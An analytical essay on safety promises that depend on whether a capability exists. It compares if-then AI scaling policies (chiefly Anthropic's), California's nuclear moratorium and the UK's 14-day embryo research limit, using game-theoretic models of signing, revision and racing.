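# Safety commitments that depend on whether a capability exists

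## Three kinds of promise that depend on a capability

A capability-conditional commitment is a safety promise whose force depends on whether a stated technical capability exists. For example, a parliament may forbid an experiment that no laboratory can yet carry out. A state may refuse to license a type of power plant until engineers have a safe way to dispose of its waste, and a company may promise to guard a product more closely if it becomes dangerous. Legislators, diplomats and scientists have made such promises for generations, and AI companies began to publish their own in 2023.

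The simplest case is Britain's limit on embryo research. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can allow a researcher to keep or use a human embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the line of cells along which the body begins to take shape. The Act treats the streak as having appeared, at the latest, by the end of a 14-day period that starts on the day egg and sperm mix, excluding any time in storage. When Parliament passed the Act, nobody could keep an embryo growing in the laboratory for that long. The HFEA, the UK regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, now describes growth past 14 days as increasingly possible and has recommended that the government extend the limit.

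California's nuclear law restricted new reactors from the start. In 1976, the state halted their construction and licensing until the federal government implements a solution for radioactive waste, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), exempts four reactor units by name. For any other fission plant, the Energy Commission must find, among other things, that a demonstrated means of disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The ban still stood in April 2026, when the Independent Institute, a think tank, argued for its repeal in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026).

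The AI example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it promised stricter safeguards for any model that exceeded certain levels of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic (2026) later described these safeguards as protection against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.

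### The three forms

The embryo rule is a *limit beyond reach*, a ban or limit on something that nobody can do at the time of the agreement. If anyone becomes able to do it, they still may not. California's law is an *until-pledge*, a promise not to do something until a stated protective capability exists. Under it, nobody may build a new plant until there is a proven way to dispose of the waste. Anthropic's promise is an *if-then commitment*. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general wording: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs more time to provide them.

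These sentences refer to both dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to coach a novice through making a weapon, and protective ones, such as a working waste repository or a filter that reliably blocks such coaching. Each promise's requirements depend on which of the two kinds exist.

| Form | Dangerous capability absent | Present, without safeguards | Present, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
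| Limit beyond reach (embryos) | Nothing in practice, since nobody can cross the line | Stop at the limit | Stop at the limit all the same |
| Until-pledge (reactors) | Nothing in practice, since nobody can build the plant | Do not build | The pledge ends and building may go ahead |
| If-then commitment (AI models) | Keep testing for the capability | Do not release or even store the model; delay | The developer may release the model and must keep the safeguards up |

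The if-then row follows the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, and company policy has matched it closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, let the company deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place.

Under all three kinds of promise, a promiser who has the dangerous capability but lacks protection must stop. The promises differ in the other two situations. California already had reactors in 1976, so the first column of its row is theoretical and the pledge restricted builders at once. An if-then commitment can require little more than testing for years. The embryo limit applies regardless of safeguards, and no discovery can lift it. One kind of promise can also turn into another. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, the if-then commitment becomes an until-pledge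 once a developer's model has the dangerous ability, because the developer must then not deploy it until the safeguards are feasible.

A written duty is *dormant* when it requires nothing yet because its condition is not met. The *trigger* is the event or finding that makes a dormant duty apply. For an AI developer, this is usually a test result showing that a model has reached a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. A *release condition* is the event or finding that ends a restriction. For example, the Energy Commission's finding on waste disposal would help to end California's restriction. The text of the embryo limit contains neither a trigger nor a release condition. The limit has applied since it took effect, though it was effectively dormant while embryos could not survive to day 14.

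### Who makes the AI promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety policy of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

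These promises are mostly voluntary because lawmakers have left most of their content to the companies. As of November 2026, the US federal government had largely favoured safeguards led by industry, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

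California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. But a company that must publish a framework still chooses most of the capabilities that trigger its commitments and most of what it promises to do in response, and it usually runs the tests that determine whether a capability is present.

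This could change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills in early December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. They add that one bill's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. "Voluntary" therefore means that no statute compels the promise, though the company may still face official pressure.

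### Two meanings of "lapse"

People say a safety promise has lapsed in two different situations. In one, the duty does not apply yet because nothing dangerous exists. In the other, a restriction has ended because its release condition was met or its term ran out. The two are easy to confuse because in both, the promiser can currently do as it likes without breaking its promise.

Anthropic's policy moved from dormancy to an ending within two weeks in February 2026. The version then in force required an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This was to be a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, while conceding that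 it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The duty was dormant. On 24 February a new version took effect, in which, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case and only recommends a comparable argument to the industry as a whole. Now the duty had ended. Anthropic owed nobody an affirmative case in the week before the rewrite or in the week after it. Before the rewrite, though, a more capable model would have brought the duty into force, and afterwards no model could. (Under a separate promise, the company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.)

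Someone who mistakes a dormant duty for a finished one may see no reason to keep testing, and without tests nobody will notice when the trigger is met. They may also stop preparing, although strong security can take years to build. Someone who mistakes a finished duty for a dormant one relies on a protection that will not return when the danger arrives. People can also misread track records. A developer that has honoured an if-then commitment for two years, with no model near the threshold, has shown that it will run tests, but not that it will hold back a valuable product.

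Doubt about whether a technology exists affects until-pledges and if-then commitments differently. An until-pledge holds until a protective technology exists, so California's ban stays if nobody can tell whether waste disposal is proven. An if-then commitment takes effect only once a dangerous technology exists. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a plainly worded commitment of this kind requires nothing, which favours the developer. Drafters can correct for this by adding a buffer, as the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests, so that safeguards are due as soon as tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. Anthropic's 2025 wording had a similar effect, because a model was exempt from the stricter rules only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

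### Four ways a commitment can end

The word "ended" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a promise has served its purpose or that the promiser has dropped it.

A commitment can end because its condition is met, as the drafters of an until-pledge intend. In an if-then commitment, the duty begins when the condition is met. A commitment can also end through an *escape clause*, which lets the promiser relax the promise in stated circumstances, typically when a competitor does not follow it. That condition concerns the competitor's conduct, not whether protection exists. Anthropic's earlier policy had such a clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

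A commitment can also end because its term expires. A moratorium, which is a temporary halt to an activity, may end after five years whether or not anything has changed in the laboratory.

A third way to end a promise is to rewrite or repeal it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts 14 American states that restricted new nuclear plants from the 1970s onward, some with until-pledges and others by requiring a vote of the legislature or the public. Almost half have removed their restrictions over the past decade, from Wisconsin in 2016 to New Jersey in 2026. The Alliance attributes the removals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the need for steady, clean power. It does not list a permanent site for the waste, although the lack of one was a main reason for the restrictions. The embryo limit has no release condition and no term, so Parliament would have to rewrite it to end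 it lawfully. Company policies change faster than statutes. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Not every revision removes a duty, and some add one, so readers need to check what each one removed.

Finally, the promiser can break the commitment while it is still in force. A breach does not always end the commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. The breach was trivial, and the duty changed only because Anthropic rewrote it. The order of events can matter much more than it did in that case. A developer that passes a threshold and ignores the required safeguards has broken its commitment, but it would not have done so if it had deleted the requirement a month earlier, even though the public would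 lack the same safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels, and explained why. Williams and Freund largely accept its reasons, but they also report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments.

### When a promise binds

A promise *binds* when the promiser acts differently than it would have without the promise, and does so to its own disadvantage. Both conditions are necessary. A scientist who discarded an embryo in 1991 because it had stopped growing on day seven obeyed the 14-day limit but was not bound by it. A company that promises security it was going to buy anyway is in much the same position.

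The test is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the promiser would otherwise have done. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for the first time. Anthropic says that it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its policy, and that the costs to the company were reasonable. If so, this case passes the test, but the evidence is the company's own account of its motives. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would keep its costlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. If they are right, the policy bound the company only as long as complying did not cost too much.

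A company can also take a cautious step that sets it back without having promised to. In late 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay therefore meets the half of the test that concerns whether a step sets the company back. Amodei also described it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard, not a response to an incident. Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it, and nothing in Amodei's explanation, as Mathur reports it, shows that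 an earlier commitment required this delay.

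## Why promising is cheap while the capability is missing

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model if it ever builds one gives up almost nothing when it signs. It may gain a good deal, such as praise, recruits who care about safety, or a legislature that sees less need for a new law. Any sacrifice comes later, if ever, and by then the company already has most of the benefits. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, where the plan that is best to announce today is not the one its maker will want to carry out when the time comes.

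### Plans that their makers will want to drop

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem for governments, using examples such as a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If houses are built there anyway, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Merely announcing that there will be no dams doesn't stop people from building, because everyone knows what the government will prefer once families live there. Patents raise the same difficulty, because society gains most by letting everyone copy an invention once it exists, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent.

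The algebra covers two periods. A government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is history, so a government that picks the best policy for the situation in front of it leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

Choosing a policy afresh each time gives a worse result than following a rule, unless the later policy has no effect on the earlier decision or that decision doesn't matter. In the paper's main example, a government that is free to choose the best inflation rate each year ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than one that must keep prices stable.

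For a safety promise, x₁ stands for whatever other people do because they expect the promiser to keep its word. For example, a legislature drops a bill, an engineer takes a job, or a rival signs too. They have already done these things by the time the capability arrives, and breaking the promise does not undo them. Kydland and Prescott also say that the problem does not come from short-sightedness, or from policymakers being "stupid or evil". People can therefore sign a pledge sincerely, and they or their successors may still have good reason to drop it.

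A promiser whom nobody believes also loses out, because it cannot collect the benefits of being trusted. It would do better if it could bind itself to keep its promises. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), illustrates this with the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. The right to be sued gives it the power to make promises that others will rely on. That power is not always available, as when a kidnapper wants to release his victim and the victim would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

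Schelling's remedy for distrust is to divide a large exchange into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks much at any point, and each can see whether the other is paying. A promise about a capability that doesn't exist yet can't be divided this way, because most of the sacrifice comes at once, when the capability appears.

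### A small model of signing

This model is only illustrative. Let q be the chance that the capability arrives while the pledge is in force, g the gain from then going ahead, c the loss from breaking the pledge, and b the benefit of signing. If the capability arrives, the signer keeps the pledge and gives up g when c is larger than g, and otherwise breaks the pledge and loses c. Its expected loss from signing is therefore q times the smaller of g and c, and it signs if b is at least as large as that loss.

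Suppose g is 100 and b is 20, and two companies differ only in how much they would lose by breaking a promise. One, the keeper, would lose 150, perhaps because its customers choose it for its reputation. The other, the breaker, would lose 20.

| Chance that the capability arrives (q) | Keeper's expected loss | Breaker's expected loss | Who signs | Expected loss for both if law raises c to 150 | Who signs under the law |
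|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | Both | 1 | Both |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Both, the keeper only just | 20 | Both, only just |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | The breaker | 50 | Neither |

While the capability is remote, both companies sign, and an outsider who cannot see c learns nothing from either signature. As the capability gets closer, the keeper stops signing first because it expects to bear the full burden of complying. At q = 0.5, only the company that will not comply is still willing to sign. An audience that worked this out would stop rewarding signatures, and then the breaker would have no reason to sign either. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a related case in contracts, where only one party knows how far it can commit itself.

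Early pledges are therefore weak evidence of intent. Scholars have a similar difficulty interpreting compliance with treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, but warn against concluding that enforcement matters little. States write the treaties themselves, so high compliance often reflects what they chose to put in them.

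The last two columns of the table support a more hopeful lesson. If a law raises the loss from breaking the pledge to 150 for everyone, every company that signs will comply, but companies will sign willingly only while q is at most 0.2. The law adds 80 to what a breaker loses if the capability arrives, which is an expected loss of 0.8 at q = 0.01 and 40 at q = 0.5. A company that would otherwise break the pledge therefore has little reason to oppose the law early but a strong reason to oppose it late. The early period, when a signature reveals least, may also be the only time companies will agree to a pledge with real penalties. A legislature does not need their consent, but they will lobby it.

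The length of the pledge also matters, because the capability is more likely to arrive during a longer one. If the chance of arrival is 5 per cent a year, q is about 0.19 over four years and 0.23 over five, so under the law both companies would accept a four-year pledge but refuse a five-year one. If the yearly chance is 25 per cent or more, they would refuse even a one-year pledge.

The model assumes that every signer wants to go ahead, which is often false. A scientist may find an experiment repugnant, and a general may see no use for a weapon. For them, g is zero or less, so the pledge does not stop them from doing anything they want to do.

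The model also treats c as fixed, although it may shrink over time. Staff who cared about the promise leave, journalists lose interest, and a later legislature can repeal a penalty. If the keeper's c started at 150 and shrank by a tenth each year, it would be below 100 after four years, and the keeper would become a breaker even though no one had decided to deceive.

### Least is known when agreement is easiest

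Strong pledges are hard to justify early, even if that is when they are easiest to agree. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained why in 1980. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out his argument, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could have foreseen that leaded petrol or smog would be a reason to do so. The damage is now obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

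Because of the dilemma, the drafters may be guessing which capability to name when q is low enough for everyone to sign. The signing model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes they know.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and looked for choices that people could easily reverse. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, because reliance on any one is hard to escape. They add that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

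Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some ability to predict consequences. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone of correcting it. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. For many technologies, what we know falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

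A capability-conditional commitment depends on Croy being right about this. Its drafters must identify at least one capability that would be dangerous, or one protection that would make the activity safe, though they don't need to foresee everything the technology will do. If the harm comes from a capability nobody listed, the commitment does not take effect. It can also delay useful work for no benefit, if the listed capability turns out to be harmless.

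### Keeping the freedom to revise

This uncertainty is the best argument for letting promisers change their minds. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) measures the value of flexibility by comparing the expected result of revising a decision after new information arrives with the expected result of sticking to it. The difference can be large, but in one of the paper's two scenarios, the decision that leaves room for revision still does worse than the best fixed choice. An AI developer might learn that a test it promised to run measures the wrong thing, or that a safeguard it promised to install does not work. Sticking to the original text would then waste effort that could have reduced the risk.

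Being free to revise a promise can hurt whoever makes it, because that freedom changes how other people behave beforehand. A legislature will not drop a bill in response to a company's promise if it expects the company to revise that promise under pressure. The opposing argument is that flexibility can never hurt, since someone who is free to choose can always do what a rule would have required. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this argument seemed decisive against fixed rules for central banks until 1977, when the idea of time inconsistency strengthened the case for such rules.

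Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the promise specifies what to do in different circumstances. Kydland and Prescott note that their analysis can handle uncertainty by making each decision depend on observable conditions. If-then commitments do this, so a company that adds safeguards when a test result calls for them is following its promise rather than revising it. The conflict remains when nobody anticipated the new information or when outsiders cannot check the conditions.

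In those cases, the promiser judges whether its own commitment applies. Schelling describes how a negotiator who wants to give way looks for an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment that the other side will accept. He also warns that vague limits weaken a threat, because both the person who made it and the person who received it would rather find that nobody has crossed the line. Capability thresholds can have the same problem. A developer does not want to delay its product and its customers do not want to wait, so few of those closest to the decision have an interest in finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

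A company's motives are hard to infer even when it can choose between binding itself and staying flexible. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law paper, draws on experiments about choices over time. People who know they will face temptation value ways to bind themselves, while people who are unsure about the future value flexibility, so their choice reveals which problem they think they have. This inference is less reliable for a company, because one that honestly expects to learn more and one that expects to break its word will both ask for flexibility and cite uncertainty.

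AI companies' safety policies already raise this difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed policy updates at xAI and Google DeepMind and found that companies had sometimes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The evaluation acknowledges that some changes may reflect learning, or may alter only the public document and not what staff do. But without a published record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting its policy or backing away from it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the laboratories revise their commitments on their own, and that the people affected have no means of contesting those decisions.

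The case for flexibility supports letting someone revise a promise, but not letting the promiser revise it alone, just as it starts to require a sacrifice. Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and a two-year delay before any new rule takes effect. AI changes so fast that two years may be too long to live with a mistake. But delay is only one of several ways to enforce a commitment, and a shorter delay would still separate the decision to revise from the immediate temptation.

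### How a rival's progress changes the gain

The signing model treats g, the gain from going ahead, as fixed, but it depends heavily on competitors. A rival's progress can lower the gain if the first company to arrive takes most of the market, leaving little for the second. It can also raise the gain, because a company that holds back may lose existing customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

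In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop their capability, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the leader's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk depends only on the leader's position, so a firm that is behind can catch up without adding to it. Even in the version of the game where firms show restraint, a follower always races, and firms pause only when they are ahead or level.

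In the signing model, g should therefore be the profit from going ahead minus the firm's own share of the extra danger. Suppose the keeper's 100 consisted of 160 in profit less 60 in added risk. If a rival then moves far enough ahead, the keeper's own progress no longer adds to the danger, and the 60 disappears. The keeper would now gain 160 by going ahead and lose 150 by breaking its promise, so it breaks a promise it would otherwise have kept.

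Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back out of self-interest. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, and a credible promise could matter because each firm would know what to expect from the other. Faster progress on safety favours restraint, but it does not rule out racing even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance the technology. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

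The theory assumes that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people instead, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

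The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model is shared.

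*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners. A company that signs while it leads may therefore face a different choice if it has fallen behind by the time it has to keep the promise. Anthropic's later argument that some safeguards need collective action starts from this problem. An escape clause addresses the problem openly by releasing a signer if a rival goes ahead. But where rivals can hide their progress, a signer will often have to guess whether one has done so. If every signer has such a clause, one breach, or a mistaken report of one, can release them all.

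## The 14-day limit on embryo research, set before anyone could reach it

The signing model suggests that people agree most easily to limits on things nobody can do yet. An American board proposed one such limit, the 14-day rule for human embryo research, in 1979. The UK Parliament enacted it in 1990, and scientists first came close to reaching it in 2016. It is still the law in Britain, although the country's fertility regulator wants Parliament to extend it.

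### Choosing the fourteenth day

Scientists could not watch a living human embryo develop until the late 1960s, when in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm in a laboratory, began to work. After the first IVF birth in 1978, governments had to decide what researchers could do with embryos that would never be used to start a pregnancy.

In the United States, the federal Ethics Advisory Board endorsed such research in principle in 1979 and proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, a law article, describes three early groups that all chose 14 days, but not all for the same reason. The first was influenced by the fact that implantation, when the embryo burrows into the lining of the womb, is generally complete by two weeks. The other two pointed to the primitive streak.

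Kheriaty, an opponent of the research, recounts in the critical history *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that federal rules required the American board to approve any government-funded work on IVF embryos. The board's charter expired before it had approved any project, and nobody reconstituted it. The requirement stayed in force, so a restriction that the board could have lifted project by project became a general moratorium on federal funding for this work until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993.

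In Britain the question went to a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. All its members thought human embryos deserved special protection in law, but a majority wanted to allow research on very early embryos, under licence, because of its possible benefits. They needed a clear limit to reassure a public nervous about what scientists might do, and they settled on 14 days.

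The primitive streak gave the 14-day limit a biological basis. It appears at about day 14 and marks the start of gastrulation, when the embryo reorganises into the three layers of cells that form the organs. It is also the first visible sign of cells that will become nervous and other tissues. After this point an embryo can probably no longer split into twins. Some people give this great moral weight, because an embryo that could still become two people is hard to regard as one individual.

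Writing for the charity Progress Educational Trust (PET), Warnock accepted that the 14-day limit was arbitrary in the sense that it might have been slightly different, but argued that a workable law needed a fixed point. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her practical reason, which was that "everyone can count up to 14" and everyone can keep and examine records.

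Under the 1990 Act, research on an embryo must stop when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The 14-day limit applies even if the embryo develops slowly or abnormally and has no streak by then, so nobody has to argue about what the microscope shows.

An inspector can check the second half of this rule from a logbook. Researchers applying for a licence must show that they will keep auditable records to ensure that no embryo passes the limit, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. The council adds that anyone who cultures a human embryo for longer faces up to ten years in prison, a fine or both.

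In 1990 the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers. Clinics usually transferred embryos to the womb after two or three days, and the longest reported embryo culture had lasted about nine days. In the terms of the signing model, researchers had little chance of reaching the limit soon, and by accepting it they gained permission to do embryo research at all.

### The experiments of 2016

Two teams came close to the limit in 2016. Deglincerti and colleagues, mainly at Rockefeller University, published *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo*. Shahbazi and colleagues, mainly at Cambridge, published *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*.

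The difficulty had always been implantation, because an embryo normally attaches to the womb at about day six or seven and had nothing to attach to in a dish. Both teams adapted a method that had worked with mouse embryos. They took donated IVF embryos that had become hollow balls of cells, put them in a dish they could attach to, and fed them a medium designed for the days after implantation. The embryos attached and continued to organise themselves without any tissue from a mother. Their cells separated into those that would form the body and those that would form its support tissues, and cavities formed between them.

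The Nuffield Council puts the longest cultures in this small group of studies at 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments to stay within the 14-day limit, so neither tested whether an embryo could form a primitive streak in the dish.

Before 2016 the limit did not constrain anyone, so a quarter of a century of perfect compliance was little evidence of whether scientists would obey it when tempted to continue. In 2016 they had a reason to continue, because the next event was gastrulation. Almost nobody had been able to study it in a living human embryo, and some congenital defects are thought to begin then. The Cambridge scientists stopped, and would have committed a serious crime by going on. The New York scientists also stopped, though no federal statute required it and they faced only professional guidelines and the likely reaction of funders, journals and colleagues.

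It is harder to say how much they gave up. The embryos did not reproduce every feature of normal development, and they might have failed a day later. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* argues that researchers are far from using up the time they have, since most discoveries have come from the first seven days. It also questions how closely an embryo in a dish would resemble one in the womb as the days pass.

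Later work makes it more likely that the limit stops research that could otherwise be done. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a 2020 study that reported better survival in a three-dimensional culture, and studies that grew monkey embryos to about 27 days, though not yet reliably. It cautions that the same methods might not work for human embryos. By 2026 the Council was more definite, stating that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not technical constraints. That is plausible, but the best evidence for it would be a human embryo still developing normally on day 15, and producing one is a crime in Britain.

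### Pressure to move the limit

Professional guidelines changed first. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the main professional body in the field, kept the 14-day rule in its 2016 guidelines, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *On the 14-Day Rule and Other Limits* noted with approval. In 2021 the society dropped the flat ban, called for public discussion of culturing embryos for longer, and set conditions for approving it. The research must have broad public support in the country and be legal there. A specialised review must then decide whether the scientific aims justify the extra time, and ensure that researchers use as few embryos as possible.

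This replaced a fixed number of days, which anyone could check, with a judgement about each project. Reviewers can now reject a weak proposal to grow embryos for 15 days and accept a strong one for 20. However, outsiders can no longer tell from a laboratory's logbook whether it has kept an embryo too long, and whoever runs the review must also decide what counts as broad public support.

In Britain, the HFEA recommended a longer limit after a board meeting in November 2024. It argued that culturing embryos for longer, under strict regulation, could yield valuable information for purposes the law already accepts, including treating infertility and understanding miscarriage and congenital disease. The HFEA did not name a new limit in its announcement, and it stressed that any change was a matter for Parliament.

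Public debate centers on extending the limit to 28 days, double the present one. PET's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* argues that nobody could practically exceed the limit when it was set, but that research on human and primate embryos suggests scientists now can. MercatorNet replies that the committee's own reasoning does not support 28 days, because if the limit depends on when twinning stops being possible, new findings about twinning could justify a few more days at most.

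The House of Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new Act. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026), the Bishop acknowledged that research between days 14 and 28 might have medical benefits but opposed it on the grounds that individuation and identity matter to an embryo's moral status.

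Deech's proposal would change the commitment even if ministers never used the power. At present, anyone who wants a longer limit must get a bill through Parliament, where opponents can amend it in unpredictable ways. A statutory instrument would be easier to obtain, so the limit would be easier to move just when scientists most wanted to cross it.

The limit does not seem to be the most urgent concern of the regulator, the HFEA. Its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), asks for powers to fine clinics and oversee online services but does not raise the 14-day rule. In July a minister told the Lords that the government was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation, but she was answering a question about unproven extras that clinics sell to patients (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*).

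The Nuffield Council has run the most thorough public review of the rule. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes studies of the science and the ethics, a public dialogue, and a working group to weigh the options. The dialogue included a Citizens' Summit and conversations with about 200 people who came from under-represented groups or had relevant experience. The summit, announced in *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026), involved more than 100 people chosen to reflect the UK population. The organisers planned no vote, because they wanted to learn how people reason about keeping, changing or removing the rule. The council's *Public dialogue* materials use nine fictional conversations to illustrate three possible approaches, including one conversation about recurrent miscarriage between a woman and her aunt, a doctor.

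The council does not advocate any particular outcome. It planned to publish its full findings in summer 2026, then moved the date to the autumn. At the end of the year, the limit in British law was still 14 days.

### Statutes and guidelines compared

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Scientists had been limited to embryos left over from IVF, which were already too old to show the first hours after fertilisation. The new law keeps the 14-day maximum, forbids implanting the embryos, and leaves reproductive cloning and inherited gene editing illegal. The Blaze's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026), which is hostile to the law, reported that it still awaited royal assent on 1 December.

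Dutch politicians relaxed one contested restriction by a margin of three votes and left the 14-day limit unchanged. Legislators can therefore modernise embryo law for scientific reasons without moving the limit, though the vote does not show how much support a longer limit would have had.

| Place | Source of the limit | Who can change it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Statute, with prison for breaches | Parliament | 14 days; the regulator recommends longer |
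| Netherlands | Statute | Parliament | 14 days, kept in the 2026 reform |
| Australia | Statute of 2002 | Parliament | 14 days |
| United States | Professional guidelines; no federal statute sets a number of days | Professional bodies and research institutions | Review of each project under the ISSCR's 2021 guidelines |

Since 1996, the US Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to its annual spending bills. This rider bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, but it does not limit how long an embryo may grow, and laboratories with private money can still do such research. PET notes that scientists have followed the 14-day rule even in places with no relevant law or guidelines.

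The ISSCR, a professional society, dropped its flat limit five years after the 2016 experiments, while the British and Dutch legislatures have kept theirs for the ten years since. This fits the idea that a commitment lasts longer when the people it restricts cannot revise it. Scientists write the ISSCR's guidelines, but they need politicians to change a statute.

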